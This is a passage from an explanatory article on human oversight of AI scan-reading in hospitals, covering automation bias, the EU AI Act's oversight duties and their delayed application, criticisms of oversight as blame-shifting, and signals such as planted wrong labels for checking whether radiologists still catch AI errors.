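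The hospital can correct this by sending a random sample of the "normal" scans to a second reader, whose answer arrives in days instead of years. The second reader can also be wrong, so this answer is only a substitute for the outcome. Old scans with known diagnoses give immediate and accurate answers, and a department could work through a set of them each month. It can also give each radiologist a running count of their overrides and how many proved right. One person's count will take a long time to become informative, but a record like this would distinguish the few judges who beat the bail algorithm from the many who didn't.

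### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the 2026 amendments, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or do both.

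The article mentions automation bias by name. The provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These duties fall on the organisations, not on the individual radiologist. Article 26 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

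These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which would normally include scan-reading software.

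Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, though a warning did reduce one kind of error in Skitka's experiments. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act places the duty mainly on providers, although deployers control some of the causes, such as workload. They also doubt that a court could easily enforce a duty to make people aware of something. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be held responsible.

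A more serious criticism is that oversight can move the blame without reducing the errors. Madeleine Clare Elish called the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose radiologists at a hospital catch 20% of the AI's wrong labels under their normal workload. The other 80% will get through, and an investigation into any of them will find a radiologist's signature on the report. Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can also do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that too many people treat oversight as a panacea.

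Defenders of human oversight can answer that the Act never makes the overseer the only safeguard. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the person who uses it. Someone also has to be able to stop a system that has started to fail in a way nobody foresaw. And people sometimes know things the AI doesn't, as when a radiologist remembers an operation that the AI has no record of.

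The reply is convincing where the person has the time, information and authority to disagree, and a hospital can check whether they do. If its tests find that radiologists catch 20% of wrong labels, a radiologist's signature offers little protection, and it would be unfair to hold one radiologist responsible for an error that most of their colleagues would have missed. The hospital then has to change the workload or the screen, add an independent reader, or openly accept that the AI is making the decision.

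### Signals to monitor

A single figure is rarely enough to show why behaviour has changed. If radiologists used to override 11 of every 100 AI labels and now override 3, the AI may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped checking. The hospital can distinguish these explanations by planting cases with labels it knows are wrong and recording whether radiologists override them. The planted cases should be old scans, the software should remove them before a report reaches any patient's record, and staff should know that the scheme exists.

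The hospital also has to plant enough wrong labels to measure the catch rate reliably. If the department sees 20 wrong labels a month and catches half, chance could move the monthly rate by about 22 percentage points in either direction. Over six months, with 120 wrong labels, the margin shrinks to about 9 points. Managers shouldn't set a target for overrides, since radiologists could meet it by rejecting good labels.

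| Signal | Change to investigate | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, by type of case | A steady fall towards zero | The AI has improved |
| Share of overrides that prove right | A fall | Too few overrides to judge |
| Time per case, especially on "normal" labels | A fall | Practice, or easier cases |
| Wrong labels caught among planted cases | A fall | Chance, if there are few planted cases |
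| Accuracy on days without the AI | A fall | Different patients or a heavier workload |
| Share of scans the AI labels "suspicious" | A sudden jump or drop, particularly after an update or a new scanner | A real change in how many patients are ill |
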